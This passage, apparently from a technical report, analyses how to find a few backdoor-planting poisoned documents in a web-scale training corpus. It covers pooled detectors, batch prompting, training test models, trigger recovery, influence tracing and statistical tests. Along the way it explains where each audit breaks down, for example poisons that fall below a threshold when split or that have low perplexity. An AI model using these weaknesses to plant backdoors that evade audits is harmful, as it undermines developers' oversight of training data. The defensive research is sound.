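The auditor can combine small pools with random sampling. A random sample of 119 million documents, which has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, would fill 1.19 million pools of 100. A perfect pool test would give the same 95% chance of detection with one hundredth as many tests as testing each document separately, but the detector would still have to process all 119 billion tokens.

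## Checking several documents in one pass of a neural network

Pooling text saves little computation if the detector has to process every document in full. Some image classifiers avoid this by merging several images partway through a neural network. *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning* (Liang and Zou, 2020) describes one built to find rare pictures of firearms among ordinary images.

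A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. In neural group testing, the early layers process each image separately. The network then merges the results, called features, and runs its later layers once for the whole group. It predicts whether the group contains at least one firearm. As in Dorfman's scheme, only the images in positive groups need retesting.

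Liang and Zou compared three ways of merging images. Pixel merging averages them before the first layer, so the result resembles a multiple-exposure photograph. In feature merging, the early layers process each image separately, and the network then keeps the highest value of each feature across the group. In tree merging, the network merges images into pairs after a few layers, runs more layers on each pair, merges the pairs into fours and continues until one set of features remains. All three designs start from an ordinary one-image classifier and need some further training on groups with and without firearms.

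Suppose the network has L layers, layer i costs cᵢ, and feature merging happens after layer T in groups of M images. The first round then costs, per image,

c₁ + … + c_T + (c_{T+1} + … + c_L)/M.

In a network with ten layers that each take the same amount of compute, merging images in groups of four after the second layer reduces the compute per image from 10 layers to 2 + 8/4 = 4. Merging pixels means merging before the first layer (T = 0), so the first round takes 1/M as much compute as testing every image individually, where M is the group size.

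### The firearms experiment

The test set had 48,800 images, of which 0.1%, or about 50, showed firearms. The network merged features after the first fifth of its layers. In the two-round version, it retested every image in a positive group individually, while in the multi-round version it first split positive groups into smaller ones.

| Merging | Group size | Rounds | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Computation |
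|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | One | 100% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Pixels | 2 | Two | 92% | 0.08% | 56.1% |
| Pixels | 4 | Two | 64% | 0.07% | 38.7% |
| Features | 16 | Two | 100% | 0.07% | 39.9% |
| Tree | 16 | Two | 100% | 0.08% | 46.1% |
| Features | 16 | Several | 100% | 0.02% | 30.6% |
| Tree | 16 | Several | 100% | 0.02% | 26.4% |

Pixel merging missed more than a third of the firearms in groups of four, while the other two designs found them all, even in groups of 16. But the test included only about 50 firearms, so we can be 95% confident only that the sensitivity of those two designs is above 94%. Group testing also reduced false alarms, because an image had to test positive more than once to be flagged. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would still mean 2 million false flags in the reference case.

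Larger groups raised many more false alarms in the first round. The published test counts imply that, with tree merging, 786 of the 3,050 groups of 16 tested positive, although at most about 50 contained a firearm. So about a quarter of the clean groups caused a false alarm, compared with about 6% of clean groups of eight. Retesting those groups image by image took more computation than the first round. These retests would still be needed if firearms were far rarer, because clean groups cause them.

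### The ceiling on savings

The network has to run the layers before the merge on every item. If those layers take a share w of the computation, the first round costs

w + (1 − w)/M

of what individual testing costs. This never falls below w, so the saving can't exceed 1/w. If a fifth of the computation comes before the merge, groups of 16 reduce the cost to 25%, groups of 100 reduce it to 20.8%, and no group size reduces it below 20%. The saving is therefore at most fivefold, even in a corpus with no poison at all, and retesting lowers it further.

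A fifth of the layers may take more or less than a fifth of the computation. In Liang and Zou's feature-merging runs, the published totals imply that those layers took about 22%, so merging could reduce computation by at most a factor of 4.5. Tree merging begins earlier in the network, so its first round with groups of 16 took about 20% as much computation as individual testing, compared with 27% for feature merging.

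If a text detector cut compute fivefold in the reference case, the audit would take as much compute as a full scan of 2 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. That reduction is useful, but far smaller than one would expect from the small number of tests in Dorfman's scheme. Merging documents earlier in the network would increase the maximum saving, but the pixel-merging results show how much this can reduce sensitivity.

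### Counting the bad images in each pool

Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade point out in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (2023) that the earlier experiment tested each of its 50 firearm images only once. They trained a network to estimate how many firearms each pool contains, and used test sets of up to a million images with prevalences from 0.1% to 10%.

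Their network takes 100 images at a time, runs the early layers once on each, and then forms 50 overlapping pools of eight, so each image belongs to four pools. Ghosh and colleagues then use compressed sensing, a method for recovering a list of mostly zeros from a small number of sums, to identify which images would explain the firearm counts for the pools. If the network misses a firearm in one pool, the other three can still reveal it, whereas in Dorfman's scheme that miss would be final. They found that such misses were more common when firearms were rare, because most positive pools then contained only one.

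The method used about 61% as much computation as individual testing, which matches the formula for computation. The layers before the merge account for 22% of the computation in individual testing, and running the later layers on 50 pools instead of 100 images halves the remaining 78% to 39%.

Two-round testing is faster than compressed sensing when firearms are rare. At 0.1% prevalence, a million images took 5,899 seconds individually, 3,004 seconds with compressed sensing and 2,081 seconds with two-round testing in pools of eight. Compressed sensing was faster only at prevalences of 4% or more. For rare poisons, the main advantage of compressed sensing would be sensitivity. Ghosh and colleagues also tried tree merging, the design that used the least compute in the 2020 experiment, but it was not accurate enough on their firearm images.

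These classifiers learned from thousands of pictures of firearms, while an auditor may have no examples of the poison in a corpus. A second method by Ghosh and colleagues learns which features are typical of clean pools and flags pools with improbable ones, so it can flag kinds of images absent from its training data. It falsely flagged about 11% of clean pools, compared with 2% for a network trained to recognize the target. In a test with 100,000 images, mostly of cars, two-round testing cut the time from 431 seconds to 254, a 1.7-fold saving rather than 2.8-fold.

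### Merging texts

Liang and Zou left applying their method to text for future work. The closest later research on text is data multiplexing, in which a network processes a mixture of inputs and then recovers a separate answer for each. Recovering separate answers is harder than detecting whether any of the inputs is positive.

*DataMUX* (Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) applies a fixed transformation to each input and combines the results into a representation no larger than that of a single input. Merging 40 inputs increased the throughput of a 12-layer language model 18-fold on a sentence-comparison task. *Small neural nets are trending*, a Princeton news article (Schwarz, 2022), reports at least a tenfold gain in efficiency with a 2% loss of accuracy. The fivefold ceiling doesn't apply because the inputs are merged before the main network.

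Later experiments show larger losses. Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues pretrained language models on merged inputs (*MUX-PLMs*). Xu, Guo and colleagues (*RevMUX*, 2024) found that merging two texts in one of these models doubled its speed but lowered its average score on four language tasks from 83.3% to 80.2%.

RevMUX is closer to neural group testing because it runs some early layers on each text before merging. Merging two texts lowered the average score of BERT, a small language model, from 83.2% to 81.2%. Running six early layers on each text separately, instead of none, reduced the speed from 2.07 to 1.54 times the normal rate. On T5-Large, a bigger model, the average score fell from 91.9% to 82.6%. Accuracy fell further when Xu and colleagues merged more texts.

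The loss of accuracy from merging inputs also depends on the task. *MIMONets* (2023) tested merging in the attention layers, which relate different parts of an input to each other. Merging four inputs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on a text-classification task, but from about 82% to around 60% on a document-comparison task. On images, *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) reports 97.0% accuracy with two inputs merged and 93.1% with eight. These benchmarks mostly test common categories, so they are weak evidence of how well merging would work for finding one odd phrase in a 1,000-token document.

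### Many documents in one prompt

The simplest way to pool text is to put several documents in one prompt and ask a language model which of them, if any, look poisoned. The model still reads every token of every document, so pooling only avoids repeating the instructions. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) confirms this for prompts of up to 64 questions. The cost of the instructions was divided among the questions in each prompt, while the cost of each question's own text stayed roughly constant.

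Prompt caching removes most of this advantage. A provider can store the processed instructions and charge less to reuse them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, compare the costs for instructions of S tokens, documents of L tokens, k documents per prompt and a cached price c, as a fraction of the normal one:

- one document per prompt, with cached instructions: cS + L
- k documents per prompt, without caching: S/k + L

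If the instructions and each document are 1,000 tokens long and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, checking a document alone with cached instructions costs as much as 1,100 uncached tokens. Checking it in a prompt of 100 documents, with the instructions charged at full price, costs as much as 1,010, or about 8% less. With fewer than ten documents per prompt, pooling costs more than checking them separately.

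Long prompts can also increase the computation per token. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each token attends to all earlier ones. In a prompt of 100 documents, a token attends to about 50,000 earlier tokens on average, compared with 500 in a single document.

### How accuracy changes with the number of documents

Many models can handle dozens of short items at once. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify tweets, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. At 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and costs fell by more than 80% because the instructions were much longer than the tweets. At 250 or more, two OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points.

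Models differ in how many documents they can check accurately in one prompt. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, asked four models to find 93 relevant studies among 790 abstracts. GPT-5 mini found 88% of them with 200 abstracts per prompt but only 48% with 400, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% with all 790 in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found more with 200 abstracts per prompt (98%) than with one (85%).

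On some tasks, performance drops at much smaller batch sizes. *BatchGEMBA* (2025) tested models on grading translations, and most lost at least half their quality score with just two translations per prompt.

The number of items seems to matter more than the length of the text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list, using only items that all the models classified correctly one at a time. Success rates fell slightly as the lists grew to about 100 items, and were below 20% at 2,000. The test is strict because one mistake can make a total wrong. A model with 99% accuracy per item would classify all of 100 items correctly only 37% of the time.

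Xie and Alanwar asked five open models to judge the same 2,000 items in different random groups of 25. Regrouping changed 11% to 22% of decisions on two ambiguous tasks, rating harmful comments and grading short answers, although a standard accuracy measure barely changed. On the easier task of assigning star ratings to reviews, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed. The neighbouring texts and the model's earlier verdicts both influenced its decisions. A detector may therefore catch a poisoned document when checking it alone but miss it in some groups. Xie and Alanwar also cite work by Yue and Yao (2025) in which instructions inserted into one item corrupted the answers about others, so one hostile document could spoil the check of every document in its prompt.

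Grouping documents can also change the share that a model accepts, which is a problem when positives are rare. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, compared screening studies one at a time with screening them in groups of 20. Grouping raised the share that Llama 3.3 accepted by 7.8 percentage points when 2.9% of the studies were relevant, but lowered it by 25 points when 53% were. They suggest that the model may tend to accept an intermediate share of each group. Telling the model the true share of relevant studies changed none of its 6,642 grouped decisions.

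GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate changed by less than one percentage point in the three reviews with the lowest shares of relevant studies, so the effect depends on the model. But in the reference case, nearly every prompt would contain only clean documents. A detector that flagged an extra 7.8% of those documents would add 780 million false flags to a full scan.

### Averaging document embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a model produces to represent a document's content. An auditor could average the embeddings of all the documents in a pool and check whether the average looks unusual.

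Suppose a poison's embedding differs from the clean average by δ in a known direction, and clean documents vary in that direction with a standard deviation of σ. In a pool of m documents, one poison shifts the average by δ/m, while the random variation of the average shrinks only to σ/√m. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is therefore

(δ/m) / (σ/√m) = δ/(σ√m).

A pool of 100 thus weakens the signal tenfold. The table shows the effect on a very conspicuous poison, 10 standard deviations from the clean average. It assumes that clean values follow a normal distribution and that the auditor accepts a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 clean pools.

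| Documents per pool | Signal relative to noise | Chance of flagging a pool with one poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 29% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3% |

Keeping the highest value of each feature, as Liang and Zou did, avoids dividing the signal by m. In the same example, the highest of 100 clean values would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the poison would still stand out. But web text contains many odd documents, and a larger pool is more likely to include a clean one with a value as extreme as the poisoned document's.

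Neither method saves much computation, because the model must read each document to produce its embedding. A model with 100 million parameters performs roughly 100 billion multiplications to read 1,000 tokens. Checking the resulting embedding of 1,000 numbers against a known direction takes only 1,000 more multiplications, so an auditor who already has the embeddings might as well check every document individually.

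## Training a model on part of the corpus as a test

Averaging embeddings makes a poisoned document harder to detect as the pool grows. Pool size matters much less if we train a small model on the pool and check it for a backdoor, because in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor barely changed with the size of the corpus.

Aldridge and colleagues use the phrase "only defects matter" for tests whose results depend on the number of defective items in a pool, not the number of good ones. Training comes close to this, but a single poisoned document is very unlikely to plant a backdoor, while a single defective item is enough to make an ordinary group test positive.

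### Tests that need many defectives

Threshold group testing is the theory of tests that turn positive only when a pool contains enough defective items. *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) credits it to the computer scientist Damaschke. *Generalized Group Testing* (2021) defines a test as negative if the pool contains at most ℓ defectives and positive if it contains at least u. If the number of defectives is between ℓ and u, the result can go either way. For the gibberish backdoor, the experiments suggest ℓ = 100 and u = 250.

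According to *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding*, Damaschke showed that a tester can identify the defectives only if there are at least u of them. The reference case just meets this condition, since only a pool with all 250 poisons is sure to test positive. The gap between ℓ and u also limits accuracy. One fixed design described in *Generalized Group Testing* can leave up to u − ℓ − 1 items misidentified, which would be 149 here.

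*Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (Laarhoven, 2014) showed that when there are many defectives, threshold group testing without a gap requires only about as many tests as ordinary group testing, even if the threshold is half of all the defectives. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) reached the same result for rare defectives using random pools. Its proof is complete for a threshold of two but relies on an unproved conjecture for higher thresholds.

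The reference case would then need roughly 6,700 tests. With a threshold of 150, the most informative pools would hold about 60% of the corpus, so the auditor would have to train a model on 6 trillion tokens for each test.

### Why splitting the corpus in half can fail

Binary splitting needs far fewer tests to find a single poison, but it assumes that at least one half of a positive pool also tests positive. Suppose a pool must contain at least 3 of the toy corpus's 4 poisons to test positive. The whole corpus tests positive, but if the auditor splits it at random, each half gets two poisons about 38% of the time, and both halves test negative.

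In the reference case, a random half of the corpus contains 125 poisoned documents on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. The next table shows how often both halves would test negative, assuming a sharp threshold.

| Poisons needed for a backdoor | Chance that both halves test negative |
|---|---|
| 125 or fewer | 0% |
| 130 | 43% |
| 140 | 93% |
| 150 | 99.8% |

With a threshold between 100 and 125, the search would work at the first split but almost certainly fail at the second, where each quarter holds only about 65 poisons. The auditor could narrow the search further if the attack were larger. With 2,500 poisons and a threshold of 150, the auditor could halve the corpus about four times, which would still leave 625 million documents.

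Experiments on images suggest that the first split sometimes works. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Goel and colleagues in which a simple image backdoor survived after the researchers removed a random half of the poisons and retrained the model, so each half of the data would have tested positive. The result of a split depends on how many more poisons the attacker planted than the attack needed, and the auditor doesn't know that number.

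Another approach starts with a pool just short of the threshold. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (2013) combines "reference groups" with smaller groups of untested items. If a reference group is one defective short, adding a group that contains a defective turns the result positive. Van der Hofstad and colleagues note that a tester with t − 1 known defectives can add them to every pool, which turns a test with threshold t into an ordinary one.

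Both ideas need a sharper threshold than training is likely to provide. In the published charts, perplexity rose gradually as the models processed more poisoned documents, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide the effect of adding one more.

### Repeating the documents

A tester who has no known defectives can include every item t times in each pool. Van der Hofstad and colleagues point out that one defective then counts as t, so the threshold test again works like an ordinary one. For a corpus, this would mean training the model many times on each document in the pool.

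If 250 repeats of one poison worked as well as 250 different poisons, the auditor could start with a random 40 million documents, or 1/250 of the corpus. This pool has a 63% chance of containing at least one poison. Repeated 250 times, it has 10 trillion tokens, so training on it takes as much compute as training on the whole corpus. The auditor would need 1.6 such tests on average to get a positive result. The auditor would then repeatedly halve the pool to find the poison, and each halving would take half as much compute as the step before. Finding one poison would therefore take about as much compute as 2.6 training runs on the whole corpus.

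This remedy is untested, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Gibberish poisons share a trigger but have different opening text. If the model sees only one of them 250 times, the same opening, trigger and random tokens always appear together, so the model may memorise the document without learning that the trigger matters. It would also memorise clean documents, and an odd string from any of them might then make the model produce the memorised continuation. The auditor would struggle to tell this from a backdoor.

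### What one test costs

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 600 million parameters, the smallest that Souly and colleagues trained, would need 3.6 × 10²² operations to process the 10 trillion tokens of the reference case. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take 25,000 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, one test would cost $50,000.

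| Use of training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One test of the whole corpus, 600 million parameters | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Search for one poison with repeated documents, if it works | 65,000 | $130,000 |
| 6,700 tests on 60% of the corpus each | 100 million | $200 million |
| Training a 500-billion-parameter model on the corpus | 21 million | $42 million |

The last row uses the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from the original experiments. A single test adds little to the compute needed to train such a model, but identifying all the poisons would take almost five times as much compute as training the model.

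Training on a document takes about three times as much compute as reading it with a detector of the same size, but nobody has to know what a poison looks like. However, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would see more than 800 times the 12 billion tokens recommended for its size, at 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues trained models on at most twice the recommended amount, so it is unclear whether 250 poisons would still plant a backdoor in such a model.

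### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Once the model is trained, the auditor still has to check it for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. *ToxScreen* measures how well a defender can recover the trigger. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some of them comply with harmful requests, while others label harmful prompts as safe or respond negatively, either in general or about one person. The team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, mostly with 10% of the examples poisoned.

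The team compared four ways of recovering triggers. Three of them build a prompt that produces the unwanted behaviour, guided by the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. One searches for five tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three recovered a planted trigger, and they found generic jailbreaks instead.

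The fourth is a simple look-up, in which the team added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. An auditor would likely do worse, because the list always contained the real trigger and the team inserted each candidate in the position used in training.

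False detections were very common in some models. In one version of Llama, half of the wrong candidates made the model comply with harmful requests at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model asked to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so even ranking the real trigger first was not evidence of detection. In another test of the same model, the trigger ranked 345th.

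To remove false candidates, the team also estimated how strongly a change in the input affects the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers weakened this effect much more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that weakened it by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

The look-up becomes impractical for longer triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs. Trying each pair on 150 prompts of 50 tokens would require processing 75 trillion tokens, more than seven times the reference corpus. A corpus auditor can at least limit the list to phrases that occur in the documents, which the defender in *ToxScreen* can't do.

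If the trigger is a topic, the auditor may not need the exact trigger. The team planted a backdoor in one model using phrases that referred to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off up to 97% of the time. But a trigger can also be a situation that no short phrase describes, and the team considers such triggers the most dangerous.

### Tracing a known failure

The search is much easier if someone has already found a prompt that triggers the backdoor, because the auditor can then trace the output to the documents that caused it.

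One way to test part of a corpus is to make the model forget it and see whether the output changes. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that does this, Poison Forensics. It groups training examples by how they would change the model, then approximately unlearns one group at a time by adjusting the model's parameters. If the bad output persists, the method rules out that group and continues with the rest.

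Like binary splitting, this method can miss poisons that are spread across groups, but here it fails because enough poisons remain after a group is forgotten to keep the backdoor working. If 150 poisons are enough for a backdoor and the corpus contains 250, forgetting a group of 50 leaves 200, so the output doesn't change and the method wrongly clears the group. Rose and colleagues found a similar weakness in Camel, which unlearns all the data from one contributor at a time. Camel works well against a single malicious contributor but less well if the attacker spreads the poisons over several. In an idealised setting, even exact unlearning failed completely when two contributors held copies of the same poisons.

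Their own method, UTrace, scores each training example without removing any, by comparing the direction in which the example pushed the model with the direction that would make the bad output more likely. It then combines the scores of each contributor's most relevant examples and ranks the contributors. They tested it against ten attacks on images, text and malware, and designed it for attackers who may control less than 1% of the training data. For a web corpus, each website could count as a contributor.

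Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. They combine the gradients of the example and the output with a correction for the curvature of the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On their own, they often identify the wrong examples. Δ-Influence therefore recalculates the influence scores after changing the affected test image, for instance by blurring it and giving it a random label. The scores of poisoned training images nearly always fall, while those of clean images show no consistent pattern.

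Li and colleagues tested this method on two sets of 50,000 images, each containing 125 to 500 poisoned images (0.25% to 1%). The method started from one affected image and found between 19% and 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. Between 2% and 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned. After retraining without the flagged images, the attack's success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset. The best alternatives achieved this in three of the six.

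The test with 125 poisons that affect the whole image is closest to the reference case in number of poisons. The method found all of them, but only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, which implies that it flagged about 8% of the clean images. At that rate, it would flag more than 800 million clean documents in the reference case. Calculating a gradient for every document would also take about as much compute as training the model once.

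The experiments also suggest that some poisons matter more than others. In one attack, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisons, but removing them reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while removing the other 81% left it at 100%. For that attack, the number of poisons in a pool would be a poor guide to whether a model trained on that pool has a backdoor.

An auditor who has found a poison but no prompt that triggers the backdoor has a harder time finding the other poisons. When Li and colleagues started from a known poison in the training set, the method found 84% of the poisons in one dataset but only 8% in the other, where the attack remained fully effective.

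Even a partial list of poisoned examples can help repair a model. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) poisoned 0.2% to 2% of the images in two datasets and varied how many of the poisoned images the defender had found, from one to all. Retraining without the known ones corrected 41% of the poisoned behaviour on average. Their method, which weakens the parameters most important to the known poisoned images, corrected 94% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

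### Concentrating the poisons

A random half of the corpus contains only about half of the poisons. If the auditor could choose a half that keeps nearly all of them, each halving would make the poison easier to find. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) does this for images with a method called HARVEY, which needs neither a trigger nor an affected output.

HARVEY relies on the observation that image models usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It trains a model on all the data and selects the half whose labels the model predicts most confidently. It then trains a new model on that half, makes it unlearn the rest, and uses it to pick out suspects from the whole dataset again. The next round trains on the most confidently predicted half of the suspects. After 20 rounds, the model has learned the backdoor well and little else, so it can separate most poisons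 from clean images.

In the main tests, poisons usually made up 10% of the data. HARVEY found 99.7% of them on average, and the success rate of every attack fell below 2% after retraining. The whole process took less than twice as long as ordinary training. The published precision figures imply that HARVEY wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 11% of clean images, depending on the dataset, model and attack.

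If every halving kept all 250 poisons, 25 rounds would reduce the reference corpus to about 300 documents. But with one poison in 40 million documents instead of one in ten, the first model may not learn the poisons faster than clean text such as standard legal notices. The gibberish poisons are an even worse fit, because a model can't predict random tokens it hasn't memorised. HARVEY's first step would probably put them in the wrong half.

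### Letting many models vote

A developer can also limit the damage without finding any poison. According to Rose and colleagues, most defences with a mathematical guarantee involve training a large ensemble of models. In a common version, the developer uses a fixed rule to assign each document to one of many parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer.

Each poison is in only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. An attacker who adds k poisons can at worst move k votes from one to the other, so the answer is safe if

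a − b > 2k.

For 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes. The developer therefore needs at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, the guarantee covers only unanimous answers. Each model would train on about 20 billion tokens, which suits a model with 1 billion parameters. The developer would get 501 small models instead of one with 500 billion parameters, and would have to run all of them for every answer. Open-ended text is also hard to put to a vote, because two models rarely write the same reply.

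This guarantee assumes that a single poison can control a model. If it takes more than 100, as with the gibberish backdoor, then 250 poisons can control at most two models, wherever the attacker puts them. Five models would be enough to outvote those two, provided that the other three agree. Each could train on 2 trillion tokens, with only about 50 poisons among them if the rule spreads the poisons evenly. The same threshold that makes binary splitting fail therefore greatly reduces the number of models needed for voting.

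With five models, though, the protection depends on the threshold and is no longer mathematically guaranteed. An attacker who planted 1,000 poisoned documents would get about 200 into each part, which might be enough to control all five models.

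## Using what the poisons have in common

Some poisoned documents may look only slightly odd, so an auditor who inspects them one at a time can't tell them from clean ones. The auditor may still find strong evidence in the corpus as a whole, either because more documents than expected are slightly odd or because the odd ones share a phrase.

### Adding up weak evidence

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story that the statistician John Tukey used to explain the first idea. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed a second test that compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. He called it higher criticism, a term from biblical scholarship.

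In a corpus audit, a detector gives each document a score. The document's p-value is the probability that a clean document would score at least as high, so a share α of clean documents should have p-values below α. For N documents, the higher criticism score at level α is

√N × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

This score is the excess of low p-values, measured in standard deviations. The psychologist's score is −0.43. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every level up to a maximum, such as 50%, and keep the highest, because nobody knows in advance which level will show the poisons most clearly.

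Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 poisons. Clean documents' scores follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the poisons score 2 points higher on average.

| Level | Documents expected if all are clean | Documents expected with 1,000 poisons | Higher criticism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 50,589 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,137 | 4.3 |
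| 1 in a million | 1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations without any signal, using up to 125,000 tests and ignoring the very smallest p-values. The highest score exceeded about 3.3 in only 5% of cases, so the 4.3 in the table is good evidence of poison. But only 138 of the 1,137 documents at that level are poisons, so the auditor learns that the corpus contains poison without learning which documents to remove.

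### How far the poisons must stand out

Let μ be the number of standard deviations by which poisons outscore clean documents on average. The mathematician Yuri Ingster proved that there is a sharp limit to how small μ can be before detection becomes impossible. The limit depends on how the number of poisons, k, compares with N. If k = N^(1−β) and β is between 3/4 and 1, it is

μ = (1 − √(1 − β)) × √(2 ln N).

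In the reference case, 250 is about N^0.24, so β is 0.76. The second factor, 6.8, is roughly the highest score to expect among 10 billion clean documents. Multiplying it by 0.51 gives a limit of about 3.5.

Identifying the poisons requires a larger shift. Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, derive the cutoff that minimises the expected number of wrong decisions in the worst case:

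t = μ/2 + ln(N/k − 1)/μ.

The second term raises the cutoff when poisons are rare. When μ is √(2 ln(N/k − 1)), or 5.9 in the reference case, the cutoff equals the average poison's score, so half the poisons fall below it. With a larger shift, the auditor can identify most of them. To identify every poison with no false flags, the auditor needs a shift of (1 + √(1 − β)) × √(2 ln N), or about 10.1. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) extends this boundary to many kinds of dependent scores.

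All three limits are asymptotic, meaning that they become exact only as the corpus grows without bound. The formula from Butucea and colleagues also works for a corpus of fixed size, and gives these averages for the reference case:

| Shift μ | Best cutoff | Poisons above it | Clean documents above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.75 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 4.5 | 6.14 | 13 | 4 |
| 5.9 | 5.92 | 123 | 16 |
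| 7 | 6.00 | 210 | 10 |
| 10.1 | 6.78 | 249.9 | 0.06 |

If the shift is only 3.5, the theoretical detection limit, an auditor would almost always detect nothing. Suppose the auditor sets a cutoff of 6.8, which a clean corpus would exceed in only 5% of audits. The shift then has to be about 4.5 to give a 95% chance that at least one poison exceeds the cutoff.

That calculation uses only the highest score in the corpus, and higher criticism would hardly improve on it. Donoho and Jin show that higher criticism works over a wider range of shifts than the highest score only when β is below 3/4, which means more than N^0.25 poisons, or 316 in the reference case. With 250 poisons and normally distributed scores, the auditor can simply read the highest-scoring documents.

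### What the theory assumes about clean documents

The auditor has to know the distribution of clean scores very precisely. In a clean corpus of 10 billion documents, 500 million should have p-values below 5%, give or take about 22,000. If a slight error in the auditor's model of clean text raises that share to 5.001%, 100,000 extra documents fall below 5%, and the higher criticism score is 4.6 even without any poison. Errors in the tail matter too. If the standard deviation of clean scores is 1.1 instead of 1, about 120 clean documents, rather than four, exceed the cutoff of 6.14.

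In a real example from genetics, Donoho and Jin tested whether any of 3,571 genes differed in activity between two types of leukaemia. The overall p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed the scores were normally distributed, but about 0.01, or 200 times higher, when they estimated it by shuffling the data.

Web text probably has heavier tails than the normal distribution because it contains so many strange but innocent pages. If clean scores follow a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the results of Donoho and Jin imply a detection limit of about 8.5 standard deviations in the reference case, instead of 3.5. Higher criticism has an advantage here, since looking only at the highest score would require 12.4. If the tails are even heavier, with the share of clean documents scoring above x falling as 1/x⁴, the highest of 10 billion scores would be around 300.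 Gao and Stoev show that the sharp limit for exact recovery with a cutoff disappears with tails of this kind.

An auditor also needs to know whether poisoned documents score higher or lower than clean ones on a given measure. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than clean inputs in all three datasets. In one dataset, the medians were 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. An auditor who tested for unusually high perplexity would therefore be searching the wrong end of the distribution.

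An auditor can avoid assumptions about how clean documents score by scoring documents known to be clean. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) calculates how many such documents are needed for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. To flag 250 of 10 billion documents while keeping that share to at most 10%, the procedure requires p-values of about 0.1 × 250 / 10 billion, or 1 in 400 million. To measure a probability that small, the auditor needs at least about 400 million documents known to be clean.

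Those documents must also resemble the clean part of the corpus. A random 4% of the corpus would be large enough, but would contain ten poisons on average. Pages from before the attack might be clean, but the web's style and subjects change over time. In a search for faint galaxies, Mary and Roquain took the comparison sample from the image data itself, using the dark extremes to calibrate the bright ones, but text has no obvious equivalent.

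### Grouping documents by a shared string

The auditor needs much less evidence per document if the poisons can be grouped. If each of 250 poisons scores only one standard deviation too high, their average is √250 ≈ 15.8 standard errors too high, as long as their scores are independent. Poisons that teach a model one association usually share something, such as a trigger, a response or a meaning. Hu and colleagues wrote poisons on thousands of topics, in styles from changelogs to forum answers, but every poison linked the same kind of trigger to the same command.

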